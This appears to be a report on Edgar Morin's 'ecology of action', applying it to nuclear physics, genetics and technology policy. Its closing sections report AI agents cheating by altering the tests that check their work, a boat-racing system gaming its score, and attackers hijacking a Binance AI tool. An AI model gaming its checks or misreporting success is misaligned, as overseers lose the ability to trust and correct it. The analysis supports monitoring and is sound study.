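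Philosophers call a more difficult version of this worry cluelessness. In a 2000 article, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, one of whose distant descendants is Adolf Hitler. If ordinary acts have such remote effects, those effects may outweigh everything anyone can foresee. The usual reply is that killing the woman would have been just as likely to lead to some distant disaster, so the unknown possibilities cancel out and the choice should depend on the foreseeable effects.

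Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts that reply for cases like the bandit's, but not for cases with specific reasons on both sides. For example, a programme that saves children from malaria may also change the size of the population, and there are arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Morin's advice to follow and correct an action helps here if the effects appear within a few years, but not if they appear after everyone involved has died.

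### Hirschman's list

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of arguments against reform and found three that kept recurring. The perversity thesis is that an attempt to improve something makes it worse. Critics of the English Poor Laws, for example, claimed that helping the poor encouraged idleness and so produced more poverty. The futility thesis is that the attempt will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger some earlier gain. Hirschman accepted that these outcomes sometimes happen, but objected that opponents of reform claimed them far more often than the evidence justified.

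The ecology of action resembles the perversity thesis, and Morin makes the resemblance closer by borrowing Hirschman's list. He writes that an action can have three types of unsuspected consequences, "as Hirschman has listed them": perversity, futility and jeopardy. But Hirschman had listed arguments, many of which he distrusted, while Morin presents them as facts and gives October 1917 as an example. Morin also changes the meaning of perversity, calling an effect perverse when the unexpected harm is greater than the expected benefit. A dam that produced electricity but destroyed a more valuable fishery would meet this definition but not Hirschman's, because it would not have caused a shortage of electricity.

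Hirschman also pointed out that the perversity and futility arguments make opposite assumptions about society. The first assumes that reform sets off a violent reaction, and the second that society is too rigid for reform to have any effect. Both can be true of different parts of the same event, but anyone who uses both has to say which parts. Morin says only that the perverse, vain and harmful effects of 1917 appeared in the Soviet experience.

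Morin still has a good answer to the charge that his principle favours opponents of reform. Some of the people in his examples, such as Franco, were defending an old order, and their actions also had consequences they did not intend. In the 2005 lecture Morin also discusses the Aswan High Dam, which Egypt built in the 1960s to control the Nile and produce electricity. The dam held back silt that had fertilised the fields downstream, and it reduced the fish supply. He adds that it drove farmers to Cairo, which is doubtful, because year-round irrigation also let them grow more crops. But he says explicitly that these effects do not mean Egypt was wrong to build the dam. To decide that, one would have to compare them with the dam's benefits, and with the floods and droughts Egypt would have suffered without it.

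### Philosophy and political economy

A 2004 article in the journal *World Futures* praised the range of Morin's synthesis but argued that his approach to complexity neglects crucial issues in philosophy and political economy. The author considered Morin's one-page survey of Greek philosophy almost a caricature. Morin also seldom mentioned the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose ideas about nature and society were strikingly close to his own.

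The economic criticism matters more for the ecology of action. The author pointed out that Morin praised decentralisation and criticised hierarchies without referring to markets. A market is one way for people to adjust to events nobody foresaw. When frost destroys part of the coffee crop, the price rises, some people drink less coffee and growers elsewhere plant more, although few of them know about the frost. The author also thought Morin came close to contradicting everything he had written about complexity when he wrote of "control" at the global level. The author accepted a role for democratic decisions, especially local ones, and did not recommend leaving everything to the market.

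In Morin's defence, prices often leave out harm to people who are neither buying nor selling, such as those who live downwind of a factory. He had also criticised the planners of the all-oil policy for looking only at the price. As for global control, Morin wanted states to give up absolute sovereignty over matters of life and death, but he wanted the resulting confederation to have many centres, with none ruling the others. That makes the contradiction less serious, but it leaves open how the centres would settle disagreements, for example over how much carbon dioxide each country may emit, and whether governments should set those limits directly or let countries trade permits.

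## Nuclear physics, genetics and artificial intelligence: the principle applied to technology

In the 2005 lecture, Morin extended the ecology of action from politics to science. He said that Enrico Fermi worked out the structure of the atom in the 1930s with no thought of a bomb, then went to the United States a few years later to help build one. He also said that James Watson and Francis Crick expected no practical consequences when they determined the structure of DNA, but that biologists faced the problem of genetic manipulation hardly ten years later. Both stories need corrections that affect what they show about a scientist's responsibility.

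### Fermi, Einstein and the bomb

Other physicists had already worked out the structure of the atom when Fermi, in Rome in 1934, bombarded one element after another with neutrons, the uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei. When he reached uranium, he split some of its nuclei but thought he had made new, heavier elements. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for this splitting, or fission, in Berlin in December 1938. That month Fermi left Italy because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife. He reached New York two weeks before the news of fission did, so he did not emigrate to build a bomb.

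Morin also called the destructive consequences of nuclear science "absolutely unexpected". Fermi did not expect them in 1934, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had already thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, in which neutrons from one nucleus set off reactions in others. Szilard saw the military use and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Fermi's responsibility grew with his knowledge. Nobody could fairly blame him for the experiments of 1934. By December 1942, when he ran the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago, he was working for the American bomb programme and knew its purpose, so the bomb was now his aim rather than an unforeseen effect of his research. He lost control later. In 1949 he and the physicist Isidor Rabi advised the American government against developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which they called "an evil thing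 considered in any light", but President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

Albert Einstein is a better example of an action that escaped its author, and Morin used him long before he used the Fermi story. *Science avec conscience* (Morin, 1990), a collection of essays first published in 1982, reprints a lecture published in 1979 that describes an "ecology of acts". Morin may therefore have named the principle a year before *La Vie de la vie*, although he revised the essays for the later edition. He observed that Einstein felt responsible to humanity when he opposed all military preparations, and even more so when he pressed for the atomic bomb.

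In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written largely by Szilard, warning that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany might be working on one. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built an atomic bomb, and three months later the United States dropped two on Japan. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

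The physicist Joseph Rotblat checked whether the original reason for the bomb programme still held, and left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own attempt. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, some because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work.

### DNA and the pause of 1974

Morin's ten-year interval matches the start of the debate about genetic manipulation more closely than the development of the technique. In 1962, Crick attended a London symposium where biologists discussed controlling human heredity. But biologists could not join DNA from different organisms until the early 1970s, nearly twenty years after Watson and Crick's discovery.

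What happened next is more encouraging than Morin's version. In 1974 Paul Berg, whose laboratory had pioneered the technique, and several colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments because they worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety measures for riskier experiments. The American government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as experience showed the risks were smaller than people had feared.

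This correction came early, when few laboratories had the technique and most depended on the same journals and public funds. The danger also came from the scientists' own experiments, which they could stop. The organisers left aside biological weapons and the alteration of human beings. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Watson and Crick could hardly have prevented his experiment, which he carried out knowing that many colleagues thought such a birth irresponsible.

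### Science without the means to study itself

In *Science avec conscience*, Morin argues that scientists are badly equipped to think about such consequences because science has methods for studying everything except itself. He took this argument from the German philosopher Edmund Husserl, who wrote in the 1930s that modern science had gained its objectivity by leaving out the observer. This also left out the scientist as a person with an employer, a country and a place in history. Morin concludes that the researcher is "irresponsible by principle and profession", because responsibility requires a conscious subject and classical science has no place for one.

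Science moved from the margins of society to its centre. Research produces new techniques, which change society, and governments and companies then pay for the research they want. The resulting power is scattered among laboratories but concentrated again in the hands of political and economic leaders. Morin says many researchers avoid the problem by thinking of science as pure, technology as usable for good or ill, and politics as the source of the harm. He objects that experiments already involve manipulating things, and that scientists such as Einstein have taken part in politics.

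Morin exaggerates when he says there is no sociology of science, since Merton had been studying scientific institutions since the 1930s. Scientists can also foresee political effects. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would lead to an arms race. They understood the consequences of their work well enough, but had no authority over its use. This case supports Morin's argument about power more than his argument about knowledge.

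Morin wanted scientists to study their own institutions and citizens to take part in decisions, because he thought science had become too serious to leave to scientists and too dangerous to leave to states. In a 1988 talk he praised medical ethics committees for bringing together people with different beliefs. He thought these committees should make conflicts of values explicit, and that any compromise they reached would be provisional.

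### Collingridge on timing

Morin advised people to correct an action while there is still time, but he did not explain how to recognise that time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher David Collingridge showed why this is difficult. A new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, it is hard to change. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

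Acting as early as possible may therefore be no better than acting late. Suppose a technology will do 100 million euros of harm after its tenth year unless somebody corrects it. The expected saving from a single review is the difference between 100 million euros and the cost of correction, multiplied by the chance that the review finds the problem.

| Year of review | Chance of finding the problem | Cost of correction (millions) | Expected saving (millions) | Expected saving if correction costs half as much (millions) |
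|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 60% | 20 | 48 | 54 |
| 10 | 95% | 80 | 19 | 57 |

With the original costs, the best time for the review is year five. Halving the costs triples the value of a review in year ten, when people know most. Collingridge similarly advised decision-makers to prefer technologies that are cheap to correct and to keep alternatives available, since nobody can foresee every harm. This gives Morin's advice a practical test that people can apply before they begin.

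### Jonas on the worse forecast

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas discussed mistakes that would leave nobody to correct them in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He argued that when a technology could threaten humanity's survival, the worse forecast should weigh more than the better one. Morin calls every decision a wager, and Jonas adds the limit that people may risk what belongs to them but not the existence of humanity.

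In early 1939, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work on uranium secret, but Fermi considered a chain reaction only a remote possibility. When Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten per cent. According to Szilard, Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

But giving more weight to the worse forecast also helped to produce the bomb, because the worst outcome Einstein and Szilard could imagine was Germany having one first. Jonas's rule is clear only when just one of the choices could lead to catastrophe. If both acting and refraining could end in disaster, people still have to compare the two.

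In his 1988 talk, Morin took a position close to Jonas's. He said that if the Trojans had heeded Cassandra's sound warning, her predictions would not have come true. He thought even exaggerated alarms could be useful if they led people to reduce a danger. He did not consider the harm false alarms do, which includes the loss of benefits from abandoned projects and of the public's trust in later warnings.

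### What Morin said about AI and transhumanism

Morin worried about computers long before the current generation of AI. In a 1978 talk reprinted in *Science avec conscience*, he warned that computers would let a state keep a complete file on every individual. He also contrasted artificial machines, which carry out the programme engineers give them, with living beings, which invent strategies. In the 2005 lecture he still called artificial machines trivial in von Foerster's sense, and therefore predictable. Elsewhere he recognised that computers were becoming better at steering themselves, though always using software and programmes that people had set up.

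Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In an April 2020 interview with *Le Monde*, Morin said that transhumanism took the myth of human mastery to an extreme by predicting that people would become immortal and control everything through AI. He objected that medicine may delay death from ageing but cannot abolish fatal accidents or get rid of bacteria and viruses, which keep changing to resist treatment. Drug resistance is a good example of the ecology of action, since using a drug favours the microbes that survive it, but Morin did not make the connection.

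His later warnings were mostly about political control. In a July 2023 interview with *La Repubblica* (Ginori, 2023), he said that information technology and AI made possible a society of control and submission. In another interview, Politique Internationale's *Polycrises and the quest for a ‘new way’*, he warned of a "neo-totalitarianism" based on facial recognition and the monitoring of smartphones and e-mail. In *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée*, Morin (2024) again warned of computerised control and blamed scientific and technical progress for the century's worst regressions. This is more one-sided than his position in *Science avec conscience*, where he called the effects of science deeply ambivalent.

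None of these warnings mentions the ecology of action, and Morin seldom connected the principle with AI. It would apply to engineers who developed facial recognition for unlocking phones and later saw the police use it against demonstrators, but not to a government that uses it to track its opponents, because that government is getting the result it wants.

Meissonier comes closer to making this connection in a tribute to Morin published in *Philosophy World Democracy* on 30 June 2026. He applies Morin's view of action to digital systems and writes that their consequences often go far beyond what their designers intended. He mentions feedback, unintended uses and dependence, and concludes that ethics must examine these indirect effects as well as intentions. He does not use the term "ecology of action" or analyse a particular system.

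Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed fits Morin's description. The change favoured posts that prompted conversation, especially among friends and family. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, the company's researchers found that it also rewarded outrage. Some European political parties told the company that they had made their messages more negative in response.

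### The Binance theft

Morin died five months before the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the application of his principle here is this report's own. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered that month, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools.

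The case fits Morin's principle closely, because Binance used a tool in an environment that included skilled thieves, who turned it against the company. But a security engineer could explain the theft without Morin, since thieves have always used their victims' keys and passwords. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (*The Jerusalem Post*, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

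Morin's principle adds a reason to consider who might hijack such a tool, as well as what errors it might make, before using it. A company can limit the tool's abilities, record its actions and give someone the authority to shut it down. Morin's duties to follow and to destroy an action both support these measures, but only a technical investigation can show which would have stopped this theft.

### Agents that cheat

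AI agents that cheat present a different problem, and Morin did not apply the principle to them either. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps without asking a person to approve each one. It cheats when it makes a task appear successful by breaking the task's rules. For example, an agent assigned to repair a computer program might alter the test that checks the repair.

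In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

At Binance, outsiders took over a tool and used it for their own purposes. A cheating agent pursues something other than its instructions without outside interference, and its training can help explain why. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, a grader scores the results, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sometimes rewards work that only looks successful, training can strengthen the habit of deceiving the grader.

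In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished, but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

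Morin's loop of ends and means describes the result fairly well, since the score was a means of teaching the boat to race and became the end. His contrast between machines that carry out a programme and living beings that invent strategies does not fit the case, because the researchers wrote the learning procedure and chose the score, but nobody told the boat to go in circles. Modern agents are also closer to von Foerster's non-trivial machine than to his trivial one, because their next action can depend on what they have already done and stored.

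The principle does not explain why the agents' cheating rates in Gray Swan's study ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent. All the agents faced the same scenarios, so the surroundings alone cannot account for the gap. Even two Google models differed widely. The causes cannot be identified from the cheating rates alone, but they probably lie in how the companies built and trained the systems. This is useful in practice, because a developer can improve the grader, train the system again and see whether it cheats less.

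### A wait before the next model

Correction becomes harder if a flawed system helps to make its successor. A model that cheats when it checks another model's work could let faults through into the next model, which could then help build the one after it. Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, addressed this loop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) by proposing that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

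By Collingridge's reasoning, the wait comes at a useful time, because people can already test the stronger model but its successors do not yet depend on it. The other measures matter as much as the length of the wait, since waiting achieves little if nobody examines the model or has the power to act on the findings. Two or three months may be enough to measure how often a model cheats in a set of scenarios, but that is too short to show how schools, employers or criminals will adapt to it. Some faults may also appear only in situations that the testers did not imagine. Jonas would probably ask for more where humanity's survival is at risk, because a test that finds no problem does not prove that there is none.

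The ecology of action applies equally to the law that would impose the wait. Companies might hurry to finish a model before the law took effect, or release a series of small improvements so that no single model counted as "much stronger". Developers in countries without the rule might catch up. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large companies can usually afford risk assessments more easily than small ones, so the objection deserves an answer whatever the proposer's motives.

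Technology laws have had unintended consequences before. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so software companies produced weaker versions for foreign customers. The government later relaxed the restrictions, but many programs kept the code for the weaker encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it to break supposedly secure connections, including those to American government websites.

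That history is a reason to design such a law carefully, but it does not show that having no law would be safer. If the law required a wait, the government could publish beforehand what it expected testers to find in that time. After several models, it would have some evidence for lengthening, shortening or ending the wait.
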